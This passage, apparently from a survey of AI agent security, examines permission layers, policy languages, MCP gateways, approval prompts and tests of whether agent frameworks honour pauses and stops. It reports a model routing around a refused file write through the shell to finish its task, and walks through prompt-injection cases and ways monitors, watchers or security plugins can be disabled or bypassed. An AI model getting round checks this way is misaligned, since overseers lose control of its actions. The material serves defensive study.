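Microsoft announced the Agent Control Specification in June 2026 to deal with a practical problem, which was that companies using several frameworks had to rewrite the same policy for each one. With the new component, a team writes a single file, called a manifest, that states which checks apply and when. (Zenity, a security company, had launched an unrelated Agent Control Standard six days earlier, as Futurum Group's *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* notes, so "ACS" can mean either.)

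The specification defines eight points at which a check can run: when the agent starts, when it receives user input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, before the final output, and at shutdown. At each point, the host (the program that runs the agent) passes the component a snapshot of the current state. The component converts the snapshot to a standard format, runs any classifiers the team has configured and queries the policy engine. It then returns a verdict of allow, warn, deny or escalate, sometimes with text to redact, and the host carries out the verdict. In Microsoft's worked example, a rule stops an email agent from writing to outside recipients, and the same manifest produces the same refusal in Python and in JavaScript running on Node.

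The extra points would help the shop because a check that runs after a tool call could flag the attacker's paragraph before the ticket's text enters the model's context. A check that runs only before tool calls runs too late to do this.

The component also lets developers guard against allowed actions that become risky in combination. In Microsoft's example, a Slack credential is safe for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. According to Microsoft's documentation, the host can label data by its source, and the manifest can specify what each tool may receive. When `read_database` returned customer rows, the shop's host would record that the session now contained confidential data. It would include that label in the snapshot for the next `send_slack_message` call, and a rule could block the post.

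However, the component evaluates each snapshot with no memory of earlier calls. If the host loses the label, for example when it shortens a long conversation, the request looks like an ordinary Slack message. The framework and its adapter still have to track the data, which is the hardest part of the job, and enforce the verdicts. In version 5.0 of the toolkit, Agent OS still calls the new component and carries out its verdicts, so moving to a common policy format doesn't by itself put the check further from the agent's reach.

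### OpenClaw's trust model and its plugins

Defaults matter more in OpenClaw because people install it as a finished assistant and many will never change them. OpenClaw's documentation, which its maintainers checked against the source code in August 2026, describes the default installation as a trusted single-operator assistant. Sandboxing and approvals for shell commands are both off by default.

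OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, holds the chat connections, sessions and credentials. (It is different from the gateways described earlier, which check an agent's outgoing calls.) The documentation describes each Gateway as a single trust domain. People who share one can have different roles, but the roles are meant to help them collaborate and don't protect them from each other. Users who don't trust one another need separate Gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

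These defaults make some sense for one person's assistant, since that person has little reason to attack it. They are less suitable once the assistant reads other people's text. OpenClaw can challenge unknown senders before accepting their messages, but this doesn't control what a web page or a forwarded email contains. A support assistant reads strangers' messages all day, so the shop would need the hardened configuration that the documentation also describes. This configuration runs every session in a sandbox, usually gives the agent read-only access to the workspace, denies access to anyone without an assigned role and schedules regular security audits, among other measures. OpenClaw therefore has strong isolation built in, but for users who leave it off, a recently added plugin may be the only check that runs.

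Several developers have written security plugins for OpenClaw, and *ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares them. ClawBands and OpenClaw Safety Guardian monitor the agent's behaviour but don't protect its configuration files. SecureClaw protects those files but doesn't log what the agent does while running. No existing tool in the comparison covered more than three of the seven kinds of attack tested.

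A developer cannot promise that nobody will bypass such a plugin. Native OpenClaw plugins run inside the main process without a sandbox, so any other plugin there could interfere with the check. Liu and colleagues also point out that a security plugin can be removed with the same commands as any other module, and that a single malicious instruction to the agent could uninstall it. Even an intact plugin relies on rules written in advance, which may miss a new kind of attack. Operators can reduce the risk by restricting which plugins may load and pinning their versions. At best, the developer can claim that the plugin checks every call that reaches its hook, as long as nobody removes or alters the plugin.

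mosiddi describes a way to move the rules further from OpenClaw by running Microsoft's toolkit in a separate container beside OpenClaw's, an arrangement known as a sidecar. An attacker who controls OpenClaw's process then can't simply rewrite the policy engine's memory. But OpenClaw still has to send its calls to the sidecar, and hostile code can skip the check if OpenClaw's container can connect directly to Slack.

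### ClawKeeper's skills, plugin and watcher

ClawKeeper protects OpenClaw with skills, a plugin and a watcher. The skills are security rules, with some supporting scripts, that the agent reads as part of its instructions. The plugin runs inside OpenClaw and scans for unsafe settings, detects changes to important files and logs activity. The watcher is a second OpenClaw agent that does no work for the user. It receives a live record of the main agent's session and can signal that agent to stop or to ask the user for confirmation.

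Liu and colleagues tested ClawKeeper on 140 attacks, 20 in each of seven categories, and two people judged every outcome. It stopped 85 to 90% of the attacks in each category, 123 of the 140 overall, while the best existing tool in each category stopped 45 to 70%. That is a large improvement, but with only 20 attacks per category, a difference of five percentage points is a single attack. The researchers built both the defence and the test, which included no ordinary tasks and so didn't measure how often ClawKeeper interferes with legitimate work. Liu and colleagues rank the watcher as the safest part and the skills as the weakest, but the main results are for the whole package and don't show how much each part contributed.

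One of their demonstrations shows how much the parts overlap. Before the plugin was installed, OpenClaw printed a text file containing GitHub passwords. With the plugin, it withheld the passwords and showed the rest of the file. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to safety rules the plugin had inserted into `AGENTS.md`, a file of instructions that the model reads. They present the plugin as a layer of hard-coded enforcement, but in this case the protection depended on the model following its instructions, and a well-written attack might persuade it to ignore them.

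The watcher addresses some of these objections. It runs as a separate process, and Liu and colleagues argue that instructions given to the main agent can't disable or uninstall it. They also report that it stopped about 90% of attacks at first and 95% after processing 100 cases, although these cases came from the same seven categories. Running it takes roughly the same resources as running a second OpenClaw on the same machine. A company can instead use one remote watcher for many agents, but it then has to send their session data to the watcher's server.

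The watcher is only partly separate from the main agent. It gets its information from plugins inside the main agent, and when it detects a threat, it signals the main agent to pause. An attacker who removes or alters those plugins can leave the watcher running but receiving no information. To be safe, the main agent would have to stop whenever its connection to the watcher failed. If both agents run under the same user account without a sandbox, the main agent's shell may also be able to shut the watcher down. The watcher is also a language model, so text that misleads the main agent might mislead it as well.

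### Gateways for the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A tool server sends the agent's client the name, description and expected parameters of each of its tools. The model uses the descriptions to choose a tool, the client sends the request, and the server carries it out. Microsoft points out that the protocol has no step for checking whether the agent may make the call. A gateway between the client and the servers can add this check.

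When Microsoft's toolkit fills this role, it checks the tool descriptions, each call and each response. The model reads the descriptions as text, so a malicious server can hide instructions in them. Suppose the shop connects its assistant to an outside courier's `track_parcel` tool, and its description contains an instruction to include the customer's full record with every query. A gateway can scan the description and block it before the model reads it, whereas a hook that runs before tool calls can only try to catch the resulting request.

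A gateway can't check calls that don't pass through it. Many frameworks edit files and run shell commands themselves, without using the protocol. If the shop's assistant had a shell, it could send the customer list straight to Slack's web address. Someone might also connect the agent to a server that the gateway's operator doesn't know about. Microsoft says its toolkit covers this risk only partially.

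Even for calls that pass through it, a gateway normally lacks the history behind each request, and as of April 2026 Microsoft's version did not link separate calls. It also cannot monitor what a server does with the data it receives. For example, the courier's server could answer a legitimate parcel query correctly and also sell the customer's address, and the response would look normal.

The shop can do little about a dishonest courier except send it less data. But it can close the routes around the gateway with network rules that allow the assistant to connect only to the gateway.

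## Writing the rules and deciding when to ask a person

A hook or gateway enforces only the rules people write for it, and the customer-list leak in Microsoft's example broke none of them. Even for an assistant with two tools, it is hard to write rules that stop such a leak without stopping the agent's work.

### Outcomes, defaults and conflicts

Most policies allow a tool call, refuse it or refer it to a person. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a rule language with slightly more options. Each rule has a trigger (such as a bank transfer the agent is about to make), a condition and a response. The response can stop the agent, ask the user, run a substitute action chosen by the rule's author, or tell the model to re-examine its plan. In the paper's example, a user regularly sends money to his son Bob. A rule asks for confirmation whenever the recipient is not a verified family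 member, so payments to the son go through, but a payment to a new colleague called Bob needs the user's approval. Re-examination is probably the weakest response to an attack, because the model may already be following the attacker's instructions.

No list of rules covers every call, so a policy also needs a default. AgentSpec uses default-allow, which lets the agent proceed when no rule applies. If the shop gives its assistant a new `issue_refund` tool and nobody updates the policy, under default-allow the assistant can immediately issue refunds to anyone whose ticket persuades it. Default-deny, which Saltzer and Schroeder called "fail-safe defaults", blocks refunds until somebody writes a rule allowing them. It requires someone to list the legitimate actions in advance, which is easy for the shop but much harder for a programming agent that may need any of thousands of shell commands.

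Two rules can also match the same call. Microsoft's toolkit uses priority numbers to decide which one applies. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies refusals before permissions, so a permission can't override a refusal. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries the most specific rule first, so a narrow permission can override a broad refusal. If the shop refuses all posts to outsiders but permits posts to its courier, the courier gets its messages under the most-specific-first scheme but not under *Progent*. A policy could therefore have a different effect when an administrator moves it unchanged from one system to another.

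### Three drafts of the shop's policy

The shop's first draft lists the tools that the assistant needs:

```
allow   read_database
allow   send_slack_message
refuse  everything else
```

This is default-deny, and it still permits the leak, because it doesn't limit which records the assistant reads or where it posts them.

The second draft puts conditions on the arguments:

```
allow   read_database        if it requests one order
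allow   send_slack_message   if the channel is warehouse
refuse  everything else
```

Now the attack fails twice, at the query for the whole table and at the post. But suppose the assistant normally uses `contractor-updates` to tell the shop's outside drivers when a depot will close early. The policy refuses all of those notices, even though they contain no customer data. If the staff respond by adding that channel to the allowed list, an attacker can extract customers' details again, one order at a time.

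The third draft uses the history of the session:

```
allow   read_database        if it requests one order
allow   send_slack_message   if the channel is warehouse
allow   send_slack_message   if the channel is contractor-updates
                             and the session has read no customer data
ask     send_slack_message   if the channel is contractor-updates
                             and the session has read customer data
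refuse  everything else
```

The assistant can post a depot notice from a fresh session, but once it has looked up an order, a member of staff must approve any message to the drivers. This rule is still crude, because it requires approval even for "the depot closes at three" if a lookup came first. A more precise rule would have to track the customer's details themselves, which is the purpose of information-flow labels.

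The third draft also depends on where a session ends. Ji and colleagues explain that if the history lasts indefinitely, a web search in one task makes a harmless request in the next task look like an attack. If the system clears the history but keeps the model's context, a malicious web page can plant an instruction such as "grant location access on next request", and the system will have no record of where the instruction came from when the next task begins. Their system clears both after each round. A separate model then selects the earlier entries that the new request needs, and the system restores them with the record of their origin.

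### A policy for each task

The shop's drafts apply to every ticket, but Shi and colleagues argue that a policy permissive enough for every task is too broad to block attacks. Their system, Progent, has a language model write a new policy for each task, and ordinary code then checks every tool call against it. A rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can put conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum amount or a pattern that an address must match. It can also specify whether, after a refusal, the agent stops, the user decides, or the model receives an error message and tries something else.

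In the main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the policy-writing model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model proposes restricting posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. If this instruction misleads the policy-writing model, the model will propose allowing `send_email`.

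Progent handles these proposals with a test that uses no language model. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that P already allowed everything P′ allows. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, looks for any call that P′ would allow and P would refuse. If there is none, Progent applies the update automatically. If there is even one, the update is an expansion and needs approval, however many other permissions it removes. Restricting the Slack recipient is a narrowing. Adding `send_email` is an expansion, so the attacker can't obtain that permission silently.

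The legitimate request for Slack access was also an expansion of permissions that came from the text of an email. The solver can't distinguish it from a malicious one, so the approver has to decide.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as it did without a defence. On a second test, Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools with names and descriptions that closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

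For these results, Progent approved every expansion automatically. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user, but it also meant that the solver's test blocked nothing, so the low rates mainly show that the model wrote good policies. Its first policy, written before the agent had read any outside text, brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5% without any updates. When the researchers added text telling the model to allow every tool, attacks succeeded only slightly more often.

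With a human reviewer, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to zero. But Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewer would never grant unrestricted access to a money-transfer tool and would reject malicious addresses, which comes close to assuming the result. Only 6% of updates needed approval, which may matter more in practice because a person who sees few requests has time to read them.

### Rules about sequences, origins and quantities

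Progent's rules test one call at a time, although its policy can change between calls. The rules in SEAgent, a framework by Ji and colleagues, take the sequence of events into account. SEAgent applies mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules for the whole system instead of leaving each program or user to decide. Its policy format borrows from SELinux's.

SEAgent records each task as a graph, with an arrow wherever information passes between a user, an agent, a tool or a database. Every tool has labels that describe, for example, whether it reads or writes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is personal or unverified. A rule describes a path through the graph. One sample rule refuses any sensitive write or command if unverified outside content came earlier on the path. The shop could write a similar rule to block paths from personal data to an outside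 channel. If it later added a courier's tool, someone would only have to label the tool for the existing rules to apply.

No attack succeeded against SEAgent in the AgentDojo and InjecAgent tests. However, it allows any path that no rule matches, so it depends on correct labels and on someone having foreseen the path an attack takes. On a separate set of tasks without attacks, it wrongly blocked two. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove these false alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the change would also let an attacker's edit influence the same actions.

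*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for requirements about where an argument came from or how often an action may happen. In its example, an agent must send Alice the public parts of a private report, once. The message body must come from a function that removes the private fields, and the address must match the result of one designated directory lookup. The policy allows only one attempt, even if that attempt fails. Both the user's permissions and a separate limit set by the application must allow the call.

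The shop could use the same idea to improve its third draft by requiring every message to the drivers to come from a function that fills in only a depot name and a closing time. The assistant could then post after a customer lookup without asking anyone, because the function would have no place for a customer's details.

People writing such a policy can easily leave out a requirement. Shivakumar and colleagues' first version checked only that the message was public, so it let the agent send Alice any public text. They then required the body to come from the cleaning function. An attacker's text could still qualify by passing through that function, so they also required the function's input to be the private report.

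Changing a policy later is risky when permissions can run out, because widening one permission can block a legitimate task and allow a harmful one. Suppose an agent's first permission lets it delete record B once, its second lets it delete record A once, and the monitor counts each deletion against the first permission that fits. Somebody then widens the first permission to cover either record. If the agent deletes A, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, which it could have done before the change. It can also delete A again, because the second permission is still unused.

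Agenra checks for the first of these problems by testing whether the new policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one did. Progent tests the reverse, that the new policy allows nothing extra. A team that edits a live policy needs both kinds of check. On 51 revisions that the researchers wrote themselves, Agenra's check certified all 21 that kept every legitimate workflow and none of the 30 that broke one. It also certified an increase in the number of reports the agent may send, which breaks no workflow but permits a second send that the task forbids.

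### Rules from people and rules from a model

Wang and colleagues compared hand-written AgentSpec rules with rules that OpenAI's o1 model generated from descriptions and examples. When they gave a programming agent risky instructions, the hand-written rules caught over 90% of the unsafe programs it produced. The generated rules caught 87.26% of risky code in cases the model had not seen. For a simulated household robot, 95.56% of the generated rules' alarms were correct, but the rules found only 70.96% of the hazards. No hazardous task succeeded under the hand-written rules. For a simulated car, the hand-written rules prevented traffic violations in all eight scenarios and the generated rules in five.

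The people had an advantage because they wrote their rules from the test's own descriptions of the risks. Their rules also raised false alarms. The researchers counted 333 flagged programs from the programming agent and let 58 of them run after finding them harmless.

People can't write a separate policy for every ticket, but a model can. One compromise is to combine a few fixed rules from the organisation with a generated policy for each task. Progent supports this and checks the fixed rules first. Their decision to refuse or allow a call is final, so a manipulated model can't undo a fixed refusal. But if the shop wrote "allow `read_database`" as a fixed rule, the assistant could export the whole table even on a task whose own policy allowed it to read only one order. Fixed rules for sensitive tools should therefore mostly be refusals.

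*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises both ways of writing Progent's policies. People make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and malicious text in a tool's result may lead the update mechanism to loosen the limits. The solver requests approval before an update can loosen them, but this helps only if the approver refuses.

Generated policies have a more serious problem in the shop. Progent derives the first policy from the user's request, which it assumes is honest, but the shop's requests come from strangers. If the model treats an attacker's ticket as the task, the policy may well allow access to every customer record and the contractors' channel. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) write that a customer-service agent must not let any one user's wishes determine its permissions, and cite a report that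 hackers used Meta's support bot to seize Instagram accounts. The shop could avoid this problem by always giving the model the same task, "answer this delivery enquiry", and letting the agent read the ticket later as untrusted data.

### Asking a person

Every approach so far leaves some decisions to a person. Michael and Roesner studied how this works in 21 research systems and five commercial products, which they tried out in May and June 2026. They found that the products mostly offered two extremes: frequent requests for approval, or an automatic reviewer that users could barely see or control.

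ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that required a permission, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking, and they couldn't set any permissions for it. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had an automatic reviewer that was off by default, but users who switched it on had to accept it for every tool in the session. The Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even under its "Needs approval" setting. In Claude Cowork, users could not withdraw a folder permission from an old session, and reopening the session restored its access.

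Many of the research systems avoided constant prompts or enforced their rules with ordinary code, but only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Another two turned a user's answers into lasting rules that the user could not reverse. SEAgent's prompt is well designed in that it shows the suspicious path and refuses by default, but it also offers "Always allow this pattern", so one hasty click can create a permanent exception.

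Michael and Roesner warn that frequent prompts cause fatigue, and that tired users ignore warnings or grant too much. They cite studies of privacy controls and security warnings in other software, and their own study examined the products' behaviour without measuring how people answered prompts. The warning is still plausible for agents because nearly every request in ordinary use will be legitimate, so a user who approves everything will be right nearly every time and has little reason to start reading the prompts. The AgentSpec researchers refused most of the programs that their rules flagged, but they were experts inspecting code from a test made up of risky instructions.

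A prompt is more useful if the user can tell exactly what will happen. "Allow Slack?" gives the shop's staff almost nothing to judge, while a request that shows the channel and the full text lets them spot a customer's address. The approval should cover only that message. In Agenra, an approval applies to one exact call, and the monitor uses it up before the tool runs. If the agent edits the text afterwards, or tries to send the same text again, it needs a new approval. An approval also can't override the other rules, so the raw report stays blocked even if a reviewer accepts it by mistake. However, Agenra checks only that an approval exists, not whether the reviewer considered the request carefully.

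Some products use a model to make these decisions instead. In Claude Code's auto mode, which users can turn on or off, a language model approves or rejects actions. Another setting, `bypassPermissions`, removes the model reviewer too. A model isn't subject to prompt fatigue, and it can consider the meaning of a message where a rule can only compare channel names. But it can make mistakes on ordinary requests, and attackers can write text to fool it. Shi and colleagues tested three prompt-injection classifiers on AgentDojo and found that all three had high rates of missed attacks and false alarms. Those classifiers inspect incoming text, whereas auto mode judges actions, so the result doesn't carry over directly.

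A team considering automatic approval should look separately at the share of harmful actions the reviewer approves and the share of harmless actions it blocks, because if one action in a thousand were harmful, a reviewer that approved everything would still be right 99.9% of the time. An automatic reviewer is safest behind fixed refusal rules, where its mistakes can affect only the calls those rules leave open.

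### Harm within the rules

Ji and colleagues' formal model defines the ideal policy as one that allows only the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil each request. Any action outside that set is an abuse of privilege. They acknowledge that this set is often unknown in advance. Every policy a person writes is an approximation of it, and an attacker can use whatever the approximation allows.

Even the exact set of privileges a task needs would not stop every attack. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within those privileges. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel, and a hotel's web page contains text that persuades the agent to choose it over a better one. The agent must be able to book hotels, so the booking breaks no rule. The researchers left two such attacks out of their AgentDojo tests, arguing that someone who controls the hotel's information could falsify it, which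 a person could not detect either. They also exclude attacks that affect only what the agent writes to its user, because Progent checks only tool calls.

The shop's third draft has the same difficulty. A customer could falsely claim that a parcel never arrived. The assistant would look up the order and ask the warehouse to send a replacement, and the policy would allow both calls. Whether the request serves the shop depends on whether the parcel arrived, which can't be determined from the calls' arguments or the session history.

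## Checking that no action goes around the layer

The shop's third draft requires approval before customer details can reach the outside drivers, but the rule works only if the assistant's request reaches the code that applies it. This requirement is called complete mediation. To meet it, a team has to list every channel by which the agent can affect the outside world, route each one through the check, and test that an action the check blocks or pauses doesn't happen.

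### Listing the channels and forcing them through the check

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves that a monitor can keep an agent within a written contract even if the model is hostile. The proof assumes that the monitor receives every outside effect before it happens, so it doesn't cover effects that go around the monitor. Whoever deploys the system has to make that assumption true by ensuring that every real effect reaches the monitor as a correctly described event, and that no event goes ahead before the monitor has seen it or after the monitor has refused it.

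The shop's list starts with its two tools, but a typical agent has more channels than its tool list suggests:

- tool calls, including calls to other companies' tool servers
- shell commands, and scripts that the agent writes and runs
- network connections that the framework or its libraries open themselves
- files that another program later reads or runs
- sub-agents and background tasks, which may continue after the main agent stops
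- the agent's own settings and saved notes, which affect later sessions
- the reply to the customer

The reply is easy to forget because it is the agent's ordinary output, but it leaks data if the customer is an attacker and the reply contains other people's addresses.

The team then has to put the check where the information needed to apply the rules is available. David and colleagues describe an agent that tests a client's websites for security flaws. The client permits at most 10,000 requests, which may only read pages on its own subdomains. The operating system's kernel can't tell whether an encrypted request reads a page or submits a form. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can, but the agent could bypass it unless the kernel refuses every connection that doesn't go to the proxy.

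Redirects can bypass a check that looks complete. In the same example, a page on the client's site redirects the agent to a different domain. The monitor must treat the follow-up request as a new event and refuse it. A check on the tool call alone could miss this request, because many web libraries follow redirects automatically, without a second tool call from the agent.

### Testing that a refused action does not happen

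The experiments by Li and colleagues on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are a good example of how to run such tests. Each run started in a fresh container with no route to the internet. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls instead of a model, which showed whether the software would block an action whatever a model chose to do. In others, a real model chose what to do, with five runs per condition. The researchers judged the outcome from the files and processes in the container, not from what the tool reported. They counted a block only after confirming that the agent had attempted the action, because otherwise they couldn't distinguish a check that worked from a model that never tried.

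The thirteen experiments covered 25 protection mechanisms. In several, a check protected one route but left another open, such as when a refused file write succeeded through the shell. In one program, a real model used the shell this way in all five runs, four times after the file tool had refused. It did so to finish its task, with no attacker involved. Two of the three programs had web-fetching tools that checked the destination, but shell commands in all three could reach the same internal address.

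Stopping a task was also unreliable. One program reported that it had stopped a background task and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running.

Some checks did work. Two of the programs can use a language model to approve actions, and Li and colleagues tested this review with malformed replies, server errors and dropped connections. In all ten combinations, the programs blocked the action after retrying for one to three minutes.

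The researchers tested fixed versions with a single model and without the interactive interface. Five identical results out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. The shell results also come from a mode in which the user has turned off permission checks. In their more cautious modes, Codex CLI adds a kernel sandbox and Claude Code asks for approval. The results are therefore better evidence of how these programs organise their checks than of how often an ordinary user would be exposed.

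### What a pause or a stop should guarantee

Approval gates are harder to test than refusals, because other parts of the agent may keep working while a person decides. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, a preprint by one independent researcher, examines this period in six agent frameworks. He sets out four conditions that a user would reasonably expect a stop to satisfy:

1. **Approval.** None of the run's gated actions happens between the pause and the person's decision.
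2. **Rejection.** A rejected action never happens.
3. **Resumption.** Each action happens at most once, even if the framework repeats a step after the pause.
4. **Cancellation and timeout.** Once the caller learns that the run has stopped, nothing more from that run takes effect.

An action "happens" when the tool can no longer take it back by itself, for instance when it hands an email over for delivery.

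The frameworks' developers never formally promised these conditions. Khan infers them from feature names and from documentation, such as LangGraph's statement that developers can "pause graph execution at specific points" (LangGraph arranges an agent's steps as a graph). He describes the failures as a mismatch between what users are led to expect and what they get, and leaves the maintainers to decide which are bugs.

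Each test was the smallest workflow that could show one failure, built from ordinary functions with no language model. A log entry stood in for the outside action. Khan decided in advance what would count as a violation. In the approval test, a gate and an action were side by side in the same step, and the framework failed if the action's log entry appeared while the gate was still waiting for approval.

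| Framework | Parallel action ran during the approval pause | Earlier action ran again on resuming | Action ran after cancellation | Action ran after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | yes | yes | yes, on a separate thread | yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | yes | no | yes, on a separate thread | no |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | yes | no | yes, on a separate thread | yes |
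| OpenAI Agents SDK | yes | no | yes, on a separate thread | no |
| CrewAI | no such gate | not tested | yes, on a separate thread | no, but the caller had to wait until it had run |
| LangGraph.js | yes | yes | yes | yes |

All five frameworks with a gate that runs before the action failed the approval test. CrewAI has no such gate, because it collects human feedback only after the tool has run.

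This happens because these frameworks can run several branches of a step at once, and the gate pauses only its own branch. Suppose the shop's assistant asks for approval to refund an order and, in the same step, emails the customer that the refund is on its way. A staff member sees that the agent has paused and rejects the refund, but the email has already gone out.

To find out when this failure happens, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one gate and up to three actions. All 577 actions on parallel branches that shared a step with the gate ran during the pause. None of the 363 actions after the gate on its own branch ran during the pause, and neither did any of the 331 actions on parallel branches that LangGraph had scheduled for a later step. The gate therefore holds back every action that depends on it. A quicker decision wouldn't stop the parallel actions in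 the gate's own step, because they finish before the framework returns control to anyone who could reject them.

A developer with a fixed workflow can apply this result directly by placing every action that must wait for the gate downstream of it. This is harder when the model can issue several tool calls in one turn, because the model's output then determines which actions run in parallel.

LangGraph failed the resume test because it reruns the interrupted step from the beginning after a pause, as its documentation states. If that step charged a customer's card before asking for approval, the customer pays twice. The three frameworks that passed this test keep a record of completed work. Cancellation failed when a tool was running on a separate thread, because Python cannot interrupt threads. In LangGraph.js, it failed even without a separate thread.

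### How often a model would trigger the failure

A gate that can be bypassed only when two calls share a step is a problem only if models issue calls that way. Khan measured how often they do, using ten tasks he wrote himself, each offering the model one consequential tool and two harmless lookups. In the runs where the model used the consequential tool, GPT-4o called it in the same step as a lookup 14% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 4% of the time.

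He then connected four models to the real LangGraph software, using three tasks that had often produced parallel calls. In 215 of 1,200 runs, the consequential action went ahead during the approval pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek's model for none. The action went ahead every time a model issued the calls together, so the results differed only because some models did this more often than others.

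Khan picked the tasks because they triggered the problem, so the 18% overall rate is not an estimate for ordinary use. His test graph also put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another. The random workflows showed that an action placed after the pause would have waited.

Results on ordinary tasks were more reassuring. On τ-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline, GPT-4o and Claude often looked things up in parallel but mostly made changes one at a time. In 71 turns that contained a consequential call, neither model combined it with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o issued two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 such turns, and Claude never did. Khan therefore calls the problem latent in everyday use.

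It remains latent only while models keep this habit, which the frameworks don't enforce. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs that needed two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it issued both at once in all 500 runs. He chose those jobs because they needed two independent actions, but they aren't unusual. The reference solutions for 45 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks contain at least two changes. Newer models may batch their calls more or less often than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

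An attacker can also trick a model into combining lookups with an action that needs approval. Khan hid a refund instruction in a support ticket and gave the ticket to four models, 100 times each. GPT-4o issued the refund alongside lookups 95 times, Llama 19 times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 7 times and Gemini 3.5 Flash never. In all 121 cases, the refund went through during the pause meant to let a person reject it.

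Public bug reports support only part of this. Khan found thirteen reports of related failures, from three projects. Users had seen repeated steps and runs that continued after cancellation, and five reports concerned handling several pauses at once. None described an action that went ahead while somebody was deciding. Such cases may be rare, or people may not notice them.

### An added gate outside the framework

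Khan argues that if a framework runs branches in parallel and a gate suspends only its own branch, there are three possible outcomes. The framework can make the other branches wait, which slows it down. It can let their actions through, which is the failure he measured. Or each action can require approval from a component that the step's schedule doesn't control.

He built such a component, SoundGate, as a separate program. The developer wraps each consequential tool in about 20 lines of code, which send SoundGate the run's identifier, a key for the action and a note of whether it needs approval. SoundGate refuses the action if someone has cancelled the run, if it has already released the same action, or if a person has rejected it. Otherwise it holds an action that needs approval and releases one that doesn't. The wrapper carries out the action only after SoundGate releases it. Other branches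 can continue to read and calculate during a hold.

With SoundGate attached, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked, and the failures Khan had found in all six frameworks no longer occurred for the wrapped actions. The design should guarantee this, since no wrapped action can run without a release. Testing whether SoundGate interferes with legitimate work is more informative. In 20 τ-bench conversations with automatic approval, it released all 20 changes the agent made and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each. Twenty changes are too few to rule out occasional mistakes, but the delay is trivial in a conversation that lasts more than 30 seconds.

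The wrapper alone doesn't provide complete mediation, because a developer can forget to wrap a tool. Khan therefore tested two ways of using the Linux kernel to force network traffic through the gate. One runs the tools in an isolated network where they can reach only the gate. The other attaches a filter that refuses connections to any address except the gate's. With either method, an unwrapped tool's connection fails with an error, which blocks the action and reveals the mistake the first time the tool runs.

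A tool that can reach only the gate also cannot deliver an approved message to Slack. A real deployment would need another component, outside the isolated network, to send what the gate releases. Khan's isolated tests used scripted agents with no outside services, so this problem didn't arise.

A tool can also have effects through routes that network rules don't cover. It could write to a shared folder that another program acts on, or pass data to a program on the same machine through a local connection or shared memory. Khan closed these routes with a further filter on the system calls a tool may make. All three test actions escaped without the filter, and none did with it. All these kernel measures are specific to Linux, so on other systems a team would have to find equivalents or rely on developers to wrap every tool. SoundGate also cannot undo the completed steps of an unfinished action.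 If a person approves a payment's authorisation and then rejects the step that collects the money, the authorisation stands.

SoundGate comes closer than most agent controls to meeting Anderson's requirement that a check be small enough to verify. Khan used formal tools to verify a model of its central logic, then compared the model with the running code over 12 million operations and found no differences. This work exposed two defects that his earlier tests had missed, one of which let the gate release the same action twice. If a program this small and this closely examined had such a defect, larger permission layers that nobody has formally checked are likely to have similar ones.

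The approval gates that failed were built into the frameworks, and the repair, SoundGate, was an add-on. This is evidence that a built-in control isn't necessarily stronger. It doesn't show that add-ons are better in general, because SoundGate works by checking each action before it reaches the outside world, and a framework's developers could put a check in the same place. An added permission layer that relies on the framework's own pause for approvals would fail in the same way.

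Moving to a sturdier platform wouldn't necessarily fix it either. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a system that records each completed step so that a long process can survive a crash. Because of this record, each action happened only once, even after a forced restart. But a parallel action still ran while another branch waited for approval, and an action that missed its deadline still took effect afterwards. Cancellation worked only for tools that regularly reported back to Temporal. Khan doesn't count the approval result as a broken guarantee, because nothing in Temporal's documentation implies that waiting in one branch pauses the others. When he added SoundGate to Temporal, it held the parallel action there too.

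Khan designed the tests, built the repair and evaluated it himself. He repeated the framework tests in at least three computing environments and made the code and logs available for review, so others can check the central result without paying for a model. A team that depends on approvals can run a small version of the test on its own system by placing a harmless logged action beside an approval gate, rejecting the request and reading the log to see whether the action ran.

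### Holding effects at the edge of a virtual machine

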